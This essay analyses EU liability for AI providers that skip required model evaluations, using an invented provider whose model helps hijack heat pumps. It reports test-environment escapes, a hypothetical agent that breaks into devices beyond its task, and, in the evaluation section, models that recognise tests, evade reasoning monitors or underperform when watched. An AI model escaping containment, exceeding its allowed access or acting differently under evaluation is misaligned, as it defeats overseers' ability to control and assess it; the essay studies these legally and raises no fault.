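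Both incidents happened during testing, so neither involves a provider that failed to test its model. The Commission might instead object to a failure to assess the risk that a model under test would break out. The question would then be whether that risk was foreseeable. A company might say that nobody there expected the agent to attack an outside platform. The answer would be that the Code names cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks that signatories must examine, so a careful provider should have considered them before giving an agent an environment from which it could reach the internet.

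### The dispute over the research exemption

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the two incidents. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) reproduces Article 2, which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before their release on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. These lawyers argue that if an agent escapes from an unreleased model's test environment, the Act does not apply to the model or the test.

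Bloomberg's sources, however, said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act partly supports this view. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its release and use. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission once it knows a model will qualify, which can happen before training has finished. Both provisions would lose much of their purpose if the Act did not apply to a model until its release.

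The exemption covers only activity before release, so it does not protect tests on a model that customers are already using. It also excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The Commission may have difficulty relying on this exclusion, because an unplanned escape does not fit the definition well, even though the agents reached real organisations.

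The exemption should make little difference for a provider like Veldkamp. Veldkamp may have been free to experiment without supervision while developing the model, but it had to have evaluated the model by the time of release, and the exemption for testing doesn't excuse a failure to do so. Otherwise the evaluations that the recitals expect before release would fall outside the Act, and the duty to carry them out would have little effect.

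The exemption matters much more for a model that a company never sells. If the company only experiments with the model, the lawyers' reading is more natural, and the company would have no duty under the Act to find out what the model can do. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules can cover models used for internal processes if those processes are essential for providing a product or service to others, or affect the rights of people in the EU. The Act's recitals make an exception for purely internal use when a provider builds a model into its own system, but not for models with systemic risk. A developer that relies on its most powerful model to run its customer service might therefore have to evaluate it, even if it never sells the model.

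## Whether a skipped evaluation counts in European civil claims

A fine for skipping an evaluation doesn't compensate people who lose money because of an unevaluated model, so they have to sue. European claimants have two main routes. One is product liability, which doesn't depend on fault and which a new EU directive reforms from December 2026. The other is negligence and related claims under national law.

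Suppose Veldkamp releases a new model with systemic risk in March 2027. Article 55 of the AI Act requires an evaluation, but Veldkamp leaves out the part that would show whether the model can help with cyberattacks. That summer, a criminal with little programming skill uses the model to write a program that takes over internet-connected heat pumps. In Hamburg, the program runs Jana Brandt's pump until it burns out, then spreads to her home computer and deletes her photographs. A new pump costs her €9,000. The program also uses thousands of hijacked pumps to flood the website of Nordkontor, a wholesaler in Bremen, with traffic. Nordkontor can't take orders for four days and loses €400,000 in profit, although the attack damages none of its property.

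### Which losses the new Directive covers

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer must compensate people for damage that its defective product causes. Brandt has to prove that the model was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to show that Veldkamp was careless, or that it knew or should have known of the danger.

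Her heat pump qualifies because the Directive covers all property except the defective product itself, products damaged by their own defective components, and things used only for professional purposes. The second exception doesn't apply because the model was not part of the pump. Her photographs qualify because they are data she did not use for professional purposes. She can recover the cost of restoring them, but if she has a free backup, she has probably lost nothing that the law compensates. Veldkamp can't exclude its liability in its terms of use.

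Nordkontor can't use the Directive because it is a company, and only natural persons can claim for their own damage. A self-employed trader who lost the same orders would also fail, because the Directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. Both would have to rely on whatever claims national law allows.

The rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), a correction, changed the date from the 9 December originally published. Models released earlier stay under the old directive of 1985, but a provider that keeps updating one may bring it under the new rules, because a substantial modification makes the model a new product from the moment the provider carries it out.

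A directive binds member states, which must write it into their own law, and Germany did so shortly before the deadline. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a vote in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, for 8 October 2026. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the Bundestag passed the bill, and the new law applies from 9 December. German law will normally govern Brandt's claim, since she lives in Germany and Veldkamp markets the model there.

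A homeowner in Vienna might be worse off. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), consultation on Austria's draft ended on 12 November, and the government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. If Austria still had no new law when the attack happened, the homeowner would have to rely on the old one, because a directive can't by itself impose duties on a private company. Austrian courts must read the old law in line with the Directive as far as its wording allows.

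### Is a model a product?

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines "product" to include software but doesn't mention AI models. Its recitals list AI systems as an example of software and treat their providers as manufacturers. But the AI Act distinguishes an AI system, such as a chatbot, from the model inside it.

If the criminal used Veldkamp's own chatbot, this distinction doesn't matter, because Veldkamp is then the provider of an AI system. This is true even if the chatbot runs on Veldkamp's servers, since the recitals include software that people access through a network.

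If another company built the chatbot on Veldkamp's model, the model is a component. When a defective component makes the finished product defective, the makers of both are liable, provided the finished product's maker integrated the component or agreed to its integration. Brandt could then sue either company for the whole loss.

It is less certain that a model is a product when Veldkamp supplies it alone, as a file of weights. Veldkamp could make the weak argument that such a file is more like an e-book than a program, because the weights are only numbers and the recitals exclude "information" and "the mere source code of software". But the recitals include software because it can cause damage when it runs, and weights have no use except to run. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that a company that substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes a manufacturer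 under the Directive, which assumes that a model can be a product.

Releasing the weights free of charge wouldn't necessarily help Veldkamp either. The Directive exempts open-source software only if the developer supplies it outside a commercial activity, and a company that gives a model away to attract paying customers would find it hard to claim the exemption.

The Directive also covers manufacturers outside the EU and makes their authorised representatives in the EU liable as well. The AI Act requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative. The two definitions of a representative are close enough that a law firm or subsidiary appointed under the AI Act might be liable under the Directive for a defective model.

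### Is a model defective because it helps a criminal?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Veldkamp will argue that its model is not defective just because a criminal used it, any more than a kitchen knife is defective because a burglar carried it.

Brandt can reply that the comparison is poor. Leading providers train their models to refuse requests for help with attacks, so the public can reasonably expect a model this powerful to have working safeguards. The Directive also does not let a manufacturer reduce its liability on the ground that someone else's act contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of a third party who exploits a security vulnerability.

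But that rule applies only once the product is defective, and a passage in the recitals may make that harder for her to show. Courts assess a product partly by its reasonably foreseeable use, which under the recitals includes use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Writing a program to hijack heat pumps is predictable but not lawful. The passage explains a different rule, about obvious malfunctions, so a court may not apply it here, but it still gives Veldkamp a respectable argument.

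Brandt would have a simpler case if no criminal had been involved. Suppose a customer had asked Veldkamp's agent to compare the running costs of heat pumps, and the agent had broken into the pumps to collect the figures. The customer's use would have been lawful, and under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

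### The presumption of defect for breaking a safety rule

Proving a defect in a large model is expensive relative to the heat pump Brandt lost, so she would rather rely on the skipped evaluation. Article 10 of the Directive lets her do this if Veldkamp's model fails to comply with mandatory product safety requirements in EU or national law that are intended to protect against the risk of the damage she suffered. The court must then presume that the model was defective unless Veldkamp proves otherwise.

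Article 55 is mandatory EU law. Because the Code of Practice is not mandatory, a breach of the Code alone would not trigger the presumption. It is less clear whether Article 55 is a *product safety* requirement. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes the Act as combining product-safety-style market regulation with the protection of fundamental rights, and as extending duties to the level of the model. On this description, the duty to evaluate is a safety rule that applies early in the supply chain.

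The wording of the presumption is a bigger problem, because it concerns a *product* that does not comply. A heat pump without a required pressure valve does not comply. But a model that nobody evaluated may be identical to one that passed every test, so one can argue that only the provider failed to comply. US courts disagree on a similar question, whether a duty to file reports is a safety standard. Brandt can point out that the recitals apply the presumption to a product that lacks a legally required means of logging its operation, and that logging, like evaluation, produces information, though a missing logging function is at least a feature of the product.

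She could avoid the difficulty by relying instead on the duty in Article 55 to mitigate systemic risks. A model released without adequate safeguards against helping hackers does lack something, like the pump without its valve. But she would first have to prove the risk, as the Commission would in a case about mitigation, and she was hoping to use the presumption to avoid proving it.

The last condition is purpose. The Act defines systemic risk in terms of effects on the EU market as a whole, or on public health, security or society. A burnt-out heat pump has no such effect. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) contrast systemic risk with individual risk, which is specific harm to a small number of people. They also observe that systemic risk in finance has an individual side, since a collapse hurts each institution as well as the system.

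That second observation helps Brandt. An attack on thousands of heat pumps consists of thousands of attacks on single heat pumps, and it would be odd if the law were meant to prevent the large attack but none of the single ones. In the first recital of the AI Act, the European Union (2024) states that the Act's purpose is to improve the internal market, but also mentions a high level of protection for health and safety. Her claim would be weaker if the criminal had attacked only her.

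No court has decided these questions. The presumption seems arguable for a victim of a widespread attack but doubtful for a victim of an isolated one, and the objection about the product's own compliance could defeat it in both cases. Even then, the skipped evaluation would still matter, because a court that regards Article 55 as a relevant safety requirement must take that requirement into account when it assesses defectiveness in the ordinary way.

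If the presumption applies, it helps Brandt more than a deeming rule would, because the court presumes the defect itself and she doesn't have to prove what the evaluation would have shown. Veldkamp could rebut the presumption by proving that the model was as safe as the public was entitled to expect, but it might have to run the evaluation it skipped to do so.

Brandt would still have to show that the defect led to the hijacking of her pump. The court presumes this link if the damage is of a kind that typically goes with the defect, and a hijacked device is typical of a model that helps hackers. But the criminal might have used another company's model, so Brandt needs evidence that it was Veldkamp's. The best evidence is the record of the criminal's conversations with the model, which is probably on Veldkamp's servers.

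### Withholding evidence and having none

Once Brandt has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, she can ask the court to order Veldkamp to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees the documents. If Veldkamp doesn't comply, the court presumes that the model was defective.

This rule works well for the conversation records but badly for an evaluation that never took place, because the duty covers only evidence that is "at the defendant's disposal". The recitals extend the duty to new documents, but only those the defendant can create by compiling or classifying existing evidence. A court could order Veldkamp to produce a readable summary of its test logs, but it probably couldn't use this rule to order a new test.

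On its own, the disclosure rule would reward providers for not testing, because a provider that hides a bad evaluation result faces the presumption of defect, while one that never evaluated its model has no result to disclose. The separate presumption for breach of safety requirements prevents this if it covers Article 55, because Veldkamp's truthful answer that it has no cyber evaluation would then prove the breach. If it doesn't cover Article 55, the gap remains, and Brandt would have to prove the defect another way.

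The court must also presume a defect, a causal link, or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them despite disclosure. The recitals give machine learning as a source of such difficulty. Under the recitals, the claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works or why its workings make the causal link hard to prove. She must argue that the difficulty is excessive but need not prove it.

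"Likely" is a lower standard than German courts usually apply. The Directive gives no percentage. The word most naturally means "more likely than not", although a court might accept a lower probability.

Under the Directive, it must be likely that the model was defective, whether or not the required evaluation would have detected the defect. The varnish customer's claim failed because the one required test caught the danger only 40% of the time, but it would have survived under this rule. A customer who shows that the fumes scar lungs has shown most of what is needed to prove a defect, however unreliable the skipped test.

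### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The quality of tests does matter for one of Veldkamp's defences. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect could not have been discovered given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. According to the recitals, the relevant knowledge is the most advanced that was accessible, and what Veldkamp itself knew is irrelevant.

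This comes closer to constructive knowledge than anything else in the Directive. Veldkamp is liable for every defect that the best available methods could have found, whether or not it used them. This is stricter than the American rule, which treats a seller as knowing what reasonable testing would reveal, because Veldkamp can't argue that the test was too expensive to be reasonable. The burden of proof is also reversed, so Brandt does not have to reconstruct the missing result. Veldkamp must prove that no accessible test would have exposed the defect, which is hard for a provider that ran no cyber evaluation.

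The defence also refers to knowledge during the period when the manufacturer controlled the product, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. Suppose researchers publish a method in May 2027 that reveals the model's hacking ability, and the attack happens in August. Veldkamp was still running the model, so the defence may fail even if nobody could have found the defect in March. The wording leaves some doubt, because it links the two periods with "or".

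Member states may withdraw the defence for specific types of product if they can justify it on grounds such as public security. A government worried about AI-assisted attacks could try to do that for the most powerful models, but it would first have to notify the Commission.

The Directive applies constructive knowledge most clearly to Brandt, the claimant. Her three years to sue start on the day she became aware, or should reasonably have become aware, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A court may also reduce her compensation if she negligently failed to install a security update for her pump.

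### The wholesaler's claim under German law

Nordkontor needs a different legal basis for its €400,000 claim. The general negligence rule in section 823(1) of the German Civil Code protects life, health, property and a few similar rights, so Brandt could use it to claim for her heat pump, but it does not cover Nordkontor's lost profit. German courts also recognise a right in an established business, but they protect it only against interference directed at the business, and Veldkamp's omission was not directed at Nordkontor.

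Section 823(2) is more promising. It makes a person liable for breaking a "protective statute", meaning one intended to protect others, and it can cover purely financial loss. It works much like negligence per se in the United States. German courts ask whether protecting individuals was at least one of the legislature's aims, and whether the legislature meant to protect them from the kind of harm the claimant suffered. They also ask whether a private claim would fit into the liability system as a whole.

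The most important precedent on EU rules is *Mercedes-Benz Group* (C-100/21), which the Court of Justice decided in March 2023. A man had bought a used Mercedes diesel whose software reduced exhaust cleaning in cool weather. He claimed only that he had paid too much for the car, which ran normally. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had held in earlier cases that the EU rules on approving vehicles did not protect buyers against such a loss, because those rules served road safety, the environment and the internal market.

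The Court of Justice disagreed. Under the approval rules, the manufacturer certifies that each car conforms to them, and the buyer needs the certificate to register the car. The Court held that this creates a direct link between the manufacturer and the individual buyer, so the rules protect the buyer's interests as well as the public's, and member states must provide for compensation. In June 2023 the Federal Court of Justice therefore allowed claims under section 823(2), generally for 5% to 15% of the price. Negligence is enough, and the manufacturer has to disprove it.

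This helps Nordkontor by showing that EU rules with a public purpose can also protect individuals, including against purely financial loss. But Nordkontor has nothing like the certificate. Article 55 requires Veldkamp to document its evaluation, but the documents are for the AI Office. Veldkamp never promised Nordkontor anything, and Nordkontor was not a customer.

Two other rulings of the Court of Justice point the other way. In *Schmitt* (C-219/15, 2017), a woman with faulty silicone breast implants sued the German company that had certified the manufacturer's quality system. The Court accepted that the certifier's duties existed to protect patients, but held that this did not necessarily entitle patients to sue for a breach, which was a matter for national law. In 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided that point in the patients' favour, treating the rules as a protective statute.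 In *Ministre de la Transition écologique* (C-61/21, 2022), a Paris resident sought €21 million from the French state for damage to his health from air pollution. The Court held that the EU's air quality limits pursue a general objective and don't give individuals a right to compensation, even though the limits are precise and are meant to protect health. The case concerned claims against states, but its reasoning also closely fits a provision about "systemic risks at Union level".

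The AI Act's lack of an express right to damages also counts against Nordkontor, because the EU's data-protection regulation, drafted years earlier, gives people one. But the Act leaves existing rights to compensation untouched, so the legislature may simply have left the matter to other laws.

A German court could reasonably find that Article 55 protects people against death, injury and damage to property in a large attack. Courts would be wary of extending it to everyone's lost profits, because that would expose a provider to almost unlimited claims. A claimant seeking lost profits is therefore the least likely to be protected, although it most needs Article 55 to be a protective statute. Brandt would have a better chance but can already sue under the Directive and section 823(1).

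Attributed knowledge could also change the result under section 826, which covers purely financial loss without any protective statute if the defendant caused the loss intentionally and in a way that offends good morals. Intention here includes foreseeing the harm as possible and accepting it, so Nordkontor would have most of a claim if the law treated Veldkamp as knowing what the evaluation would have shown. But the Federal Court of Justice held in 2016 that it is not enough that the defendant should have known the relevant facts. It also refused to assemble a company's intention from pieces of knowledge held by different employees. Nordkontor would therefore need evidence beyond the skipped evaluation, such as an e-mail from a manager who suspected the hacking ability and cancelled the evaluation.

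### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have presumed

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims over AI, which it withdrew in 2025. The directive would have left each country's rules on fault and damage largely unchanged but made two things easier to prove.

The first was the breach of duty. If a court ordered a defendant to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system and the defendant did not, the court would have presumed that the defendant had broken the duty the evidence was meant to prove.

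The second was causation. Article 4 of the proposal would have required courts to presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system produced, or failed to produce, if:

- the defendant had broken a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred,
- it was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the system's output, and
- the output had given rise to the damage.

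For systems outside the high-risk class, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove. The defendant could always have rebutted it.

Under the proposal, Nordkontor would have had to show that the missing cyber evaluation was reasonably likely to have made a difference to what the model told the criminal. This would have been easier than proving that the evaluation would have exposed the danger and that Veldkamp would then have fixed it. Nordkontor would still have had to show that the duty protected it, so the argument about Article 55 would have been the same, and the proposal did not require any country to compensate purely financial loss. The proposal also would not have treated anyone as knowing the result of an evaluation they had skipped. The drafters wrote it before the AI Act contained Article 55, so a later version might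 have dealt with model evaluations expressly.

Some politicians want it back. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, about the gaps that the withdrawal left. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules at a parliamentary debate in October 2026, and that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. That reply is unconvincing for civil claims, because the Act gives neither Brandt nor Nordkontor a right to compensation.

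### When a claimant needs the missing result

The table shows where each claim leaves the question of what the skipped evaluation would have found.

| Claim or rule | Who might use it | What somebody must prove about the missing result |
|---|---|---|
| Directive, with direct proof of a defect | Brandt | Nothing |
| Directive, presumption for breach of a safety requirement | Brandt, if Article 55 qualifies | Nothing, but Veldkamp may prove that the model was safe |
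| Directive, presumption for withheld evidence | Brandt | Nothing, but Veldkamp must have evidence to withhold |
| Directive, presumption for excessive difficulty | Brandt | Nothing; she shows that a defect or causal link is likely |
| Directive, defence of undiscoverable defect | Veldkamp | That no accessible method would have found the defect |
| Negligence, section 823(1) | Brandt | That an evaluation would have exposed the danger and led Veldkamp to prevent the loss |
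| Protective statute, section 823(2) | Brandt; Nordkontor only if Article 55 covers lost profit | The same, perhaps with help from an inference |
| Intentional harm, section 826 | Either | Nothing; what counts is what people at Veldkamp actually foresaw |

The inference in the second-to-last claim comes from German case law. When someone breaches a protective statute and the harm it was meant to prevent occurs, courts often accept prima facie that the breach caused the harm. This inference suits rules such as a ban on unguarded machinery, but it suits a duty to evaluate less well, because we don't yet know from experience what typically happens when a provider skips an evaluation.

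### Running the skipped evaluation later

If a claimant does need the missing result, an expert with the original weights can run the skipped evaluation as many times as the budget allows to estimate how often it would have detected the danger. If 15 out of 20 complete runs reveal the hacking ability, the estimated detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%. With 150 out of 200, the interval narrows to about 68% to 81%.

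These figures cover only chance variation between runs. The parties will argue much more about what the evaluation should have involved, because the result depends heavily on how hard the testers try. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research tested models on a set of hacking puzzles at about high-school level. Earlier teams had reported success rates of 29% and 72%. Turtayev's team reached 95% with fairly simple methods: better prompts, ordinary software tools and several attempts at each puzzle. Some of the improvement came from newer models, but the team concluded that testers were still failing to bring out much of what the models could do.

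In *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei and colleagues kept the underlying model fixed and gave a hypothetical attacker only eight hours on one advanced chip to improve a hacking agent without outside help. That was enough to raise the agent's performance on the same set of puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting level.

If a claimant's expert makes the model hijack a heat pump in 2029, Veldkamp will therefore say that the expert used techniques nobody knew in 2027. But the claimant has a good answer in a case of criminal misuse. A man who could barely program got the ability out of the model within months of its release, so an evaluation that could not do the same would hardly be state of the art.

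Models that recognise tests cause a different problem. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reported more signs that the model knew when it was in an evaluation. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

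A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. But if a model is more careful when it detects a test, or performs below its ability, the skipped evaluation might have found no problem. Repeating it would not help, since every run would miss the same behaviour. A provider that broke the law by not testing could then defend itself by arguing that the test was ineffective.

How damaging this is depends on what the claimant has to prove. To show what the skipped evaluation would have found, the expert should reproduce the 2027 evaluation with all its faults, including any clues that would have let the model detect the test. To prove a defect under the Directive, the expert should use the best methods available at the time of the trial and make the tests look as much like ordinary use as possible. The weaker the 2027 evaluations were, the harder it is for the claimant to win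 in negligence. Under the Directive, weak evaluations help Veldkamp only if it can prove that nobody had a better one.

Even an exact reproduction may not satisfy a German judge in a negligence case, because the judge has to be convinced and a measured rate of 75% might not be enough. Veldkamp could also argue that it would have released the model anyway, with safeguards that the criminal would have got round. Hacker and Holweg point out that a provider that keeps its base model, and can show that the model behaved properly under standard tests, has good reason to blame whoever modified it later. If the criminal reached Veldkamp's model through another company's fine-tuned version, the evaluation that Veldkamp skipped might have been its best defence.

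## Whether testing duties make firms find out more

Before anyone can sue, Veldkamp has to decide whether to evaluate a model. Its decision depends on how much it expects to lose by not knowing the results.

Suppose Veldkamp is preparing another model. An evaluation for hacking ability costs €1 million. There is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous ability, and safeguards against it would cost €20 million. If Veldkamp releases a dangerous model without safeguards, criminals will do €100 million of damage on average. Consumers such as Jana Brandt suffer €15 million of this and can recover it whatever Veldkamp knew. Businesses such as Nordkontor lose the other €85 million in profits, which they can recover only if the law treats Veldkamp as knowing of the danger.

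### The price of not looking

If courts never attribute knowledge, skipping the evaluation costs Veldkamp 10% of €15 million, or €1.5 million on average. If it runs the evaluation and finds the danger, it will pay for the safeguards, because with actual knowledge it would otherwise owe €100 million. Testing therefore costs an average of €1 million plus 10% of €20 million, or €3 million, which is €1.5 million more than skipping the evaluation.

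The firm would skip even a free test, because the expected cost of the safeguards alone is €2 million. Public funding for tests would therefore not be enough here. In Dana's *When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution*, an article on nanotechnology, such funding is one part of a scheme that also includes mandatory and voluntary testing.

Now suppose that courts attribute knowledge to a company that skipped the test in 60% of cases where the danger existed. Veldkamp's expected liability for a dangerous model rises to

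0.6 × €100m + 0.4 × €15m = €66m.

Ignorance now costs 10% of that, or €6.6 million, and testing is the cheaper choice. If *p* is the share of cases in which courts attribute knowledge, the two choices cost the same when

0.1 × (15 + 85*p*) = 3, so *p* = 15/85, or about 18%.

Attribution can therefore be quite unreliable and still change what a company does. But *p* is lower when it is hard to prove what the skipped test would have shown. If the test would probably have missed the danger, *p* falls to zero and the incentive disappears.

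The break-even point also depends heavily on how likely the danger is.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Cost of ignorance without attribution | Cost of testing and fixing | Share of cases with attribution at which testing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | €3m | €5m | 12% |
| 10% | €1.5m | €3m | 18% |
| 5% | €0.75m | €2m | 29% |
| 2% | €0.3m | €1.4m | 65% |
| 1% | €0.15m | €1.2m | Never |

In the last row, skipping the test is also cheaper for society, because the expected damage is only €1 million. That would not be true of a danger that could kill thousands of people, but the company's incentive to test would still be limited, because it can't lose more than it owns. If Veldkamp had only €30 million, a €100 million judgment would cost it only €30 million, and at a 10% risk even certain attribution would leave it indifferent between testing and not testing. Attribution is therefore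 a weak incentive to test for the rare, very large harms that worry people most about AI.

A fine for skipping the test doesn't have this weakness to the same degree, because the company owes it whether or not the danger exists. At a 10% risk, an expected fine of €1.5 million closes the gap. That is equivalent to a 10% chance of paying €15 million, the AI Act's maximum for smaller providers. Once Veldkamp has run the test, its actual knowledge gives it a reason to add the safeguards. A fine for not testing, combined with heavy liability for those who know, can therefore achieve most of what a deeming rule would, without anyone having to reconstruct the missing result.

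### What the economic models assume

In the example, Veldkamp has a reason to stay ignorant only because part of its liability depends on what it knows. If it owed the whole €100 million whether or not it knew, staying ignorant would cost it €10 million, so it would test even without a special rule.

Steven Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) compares how strict liability and several negligence rules affect a potential injurer's incentive to learn about risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarise the results in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*. In the model, the injurer doesn't know how severe an accident would be but can find out before choosing its precautions. It cares only about average costs and has no insurance. Under strict liability, it gathers the right amount of information because it bears all the harm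 that better information would prevent. Under negligence, whether it does so depends on the details of the rule, including whether liability is based on the decision to become informed or only on the precautions taken.

When a firm skips a required test, its ignorance helps it if the court asks only whether its precautions were reasonable given what it knew, but helps much less if failing to find out is itself negligent, as it usually is under negligence per se. Louis Kaplow and Shavell suggest in a related paper that a negligence rule can make firms gather too much information, because a firm that learns exactly what care the law demands can escape liability altogether.

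Insurance can discourage a firm from finding out whether its activity is dangerous, even when the information is free. Bajtelsmit and Thistle assume free information, potential injurers who dislike risk, and fairly priced cover. A firm that doesn't know its risk pays a premium based on the average. If it finds out before buying cover, it may learn that it belongs in the expensive group. The information helps it choose better precautions, but the risk of a higher premium can outweigh that benefit. This is a theoretical possibility, and it would matter less if insurers demanded test results before offering cover.

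The bigger worry for lawmakers is that a duty to disclose dangers may discourage firms from looking for them. Polinsky and Shavell examined this in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010), using a model in which no regulator requires testing. Each firm makes a different product and can pay to learn exactly how much harm that product causes. It can then choose to prove the result to consumers. Consumers know how risky products are on average, but they can't tell whether a silent firm has failed to test or is hiding something.

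In an invented example of the model, half of all products are safe. A firm earns €16 million if it shows that its product is safe and €4 million if it reveals that the product is dangerous.

- With a duty to disclose, consumers know that a silent firm has not tested, and such a firm earns €9 million. Testing brings in €10 million on average, so the information is worth €1 million.
- Without that duty, consumers suspect silent firms of hiding bad news, and a silent firm earns only €8 million. A firm that tests earns €16 million if the news is good and keeps quiet for €8 million if it is bad, an average of €12 million. The information is worth €4 million.

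If the test costs €2 million, the firm runs it only when it is free to hide a bad result. Polinsky and Shavell prove more generally that firms in their model gather more information when disclosure is voluntary. But consumers then never hear the bad news, so voluntary disclosure is not necessarily better than mandatory disclosure. Which is better depends on how much good news the extra testing produces and how much harm the hidden dangers cause.

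Of the two liability rules they consider, only strict liability stops a duty to disclose from discouraging testing. Under negligence, firms take the care the law demands in making the product and so escape liability, and the duty discourages testing as before. Under strict liability, consumers expect full compensation, so their purchases don't depend on what they know about the risk, and the disclosure rule makes no difference.

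Polinsky and Shavell also observe that a disclosure duty would not discourage firms from finding out more if the government could perfectly regulate how much they find out. It would then be best to require disclosure as well. This is the strongest economic argument for a testing duty, because it stops firms from avoiding disclosure by choosing not to test. But they doubt whether regulators know enough to choose the tests.

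### Rules about what a firm already knows

*Commons Ignorance* (Wagner 2004) argued that American environmental law had largely made the mistake that this model describes. Wagner found that most firms had no duty to research the harm their activities might cause, although makers of pesticides and some other hazardous products had to run prescribed toxicity tests. A firm that volunteered bad news was more likely to face fines and tighter restrictions than to be rewarded. Even the duty to report an accidental release of a hazardous substance depended on whether the firm believed that the release exceeded a set daily quantity, which gave the firm little reason to measure it. Wagner also proposed reversing the burden of proof against makers that skip basic safety tests.

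Wagner's evidence is the laws themselves and the large gaps in what scientists knew about pollution. It shows that firms had a motive to stay ignorant and that information was missing, but it can't show how much of that information firms would have produced under different laws, since some of the research is hard no matter who pays for it.

The same motive can affect written records. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of an engineer who e-mails a supervisor about a possible liability in a design. The paper argues that developers have a perverse incentive to suppress such records unless rules require documentation and let outsiders examine it. A testing duty that requires no written result would leave that incentive in place. Article 55 of the AI Act therefore rightly requires providers to document their adversarial testing.

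Federal lead-paint law is a nearly pure example of a duty to disclose without a duty to test. Since 1996, people who sell or let homes built before 1978 have had to disclose any lead paint they know about, pass on existing reports and hand over a safety leaflet. An owner who has never looked can truthfully tick a box saying they know of no lead paint, but one who has tested and found it must tell every later buyer and tenant, and owes triple damages if they knowingly fail to do so.

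The rule does give some owners a reason to test, because a landlord is exempt if a certified inspector finds no lead paint in the building. As in the model, owners who expect a clean result have the most reason to test. The rule also gives buyers ten days to arrange their own inspection, but tenants have no equivalent right.

In two national surveys for the US housing department, inspectors tested 1,131 homes in 2005–06 and 703 in 2018–19. The department estimated that the number of American homes with lead paint had fallen from about 37 million to about 35 million. Demolition and renovation could easily account for that fall. The surveys measured only paint, so they do not show how many owners had tested or would have tested without the rule. The rule also took effect across the whole country within a few months, which leaves no obvious comparison group. The argument that it discourages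 testing rests mainly on its structure. New York City evidently considered disclosure insufficient, since its Local Law 31 now requires landlords to test.

### Chemicals, with and without a duty to produce data

Chemicals law offers a better comparison, because the United States and the European Union chose opposite rules for many of the same substances.

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could order a maker to test one of them, but generally only after finding that it might present an unreasonable risk or that people were exposed to large amounts of it. The agency therefore usually needed some data on a chemical before it could require more. A firm that obtained evidence of a substantial risk, however, had to report it immediately. In 2005 Congress's audit office reported that the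 EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals. An EPA study in 1998 covered nearly 3,000 chemicals that firms made or imported in large volumes. It found no public data on basic toxicity for 43% of them and a full set of basic toxicity data for only 7%.

Some firms already had evidence of risk but had not reported it. In the early 1990s, the EPA offered to cap the penalties for firms that had failed to report such evidence, and companies handed over more than 10,000 studies and reports. A testing duty would not have made these firms disclose what they had found, but an effective penalty for concealment might have.

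Since Congress amended the Act in 2016, the EPA can order tests in several situations without first finding a risk, and it must make a decision on the safety of each new chemical before the chemical goes on sale. These changes removed the worst of the circularity. The amendment did not create a general duty to test existing chemicals, so in most cases a maker can still wait until the agency asks.

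Under Europe's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with safety data before selling it. Larger quantities require more data. By the last deadline for existing chemicals, in 2018, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances.

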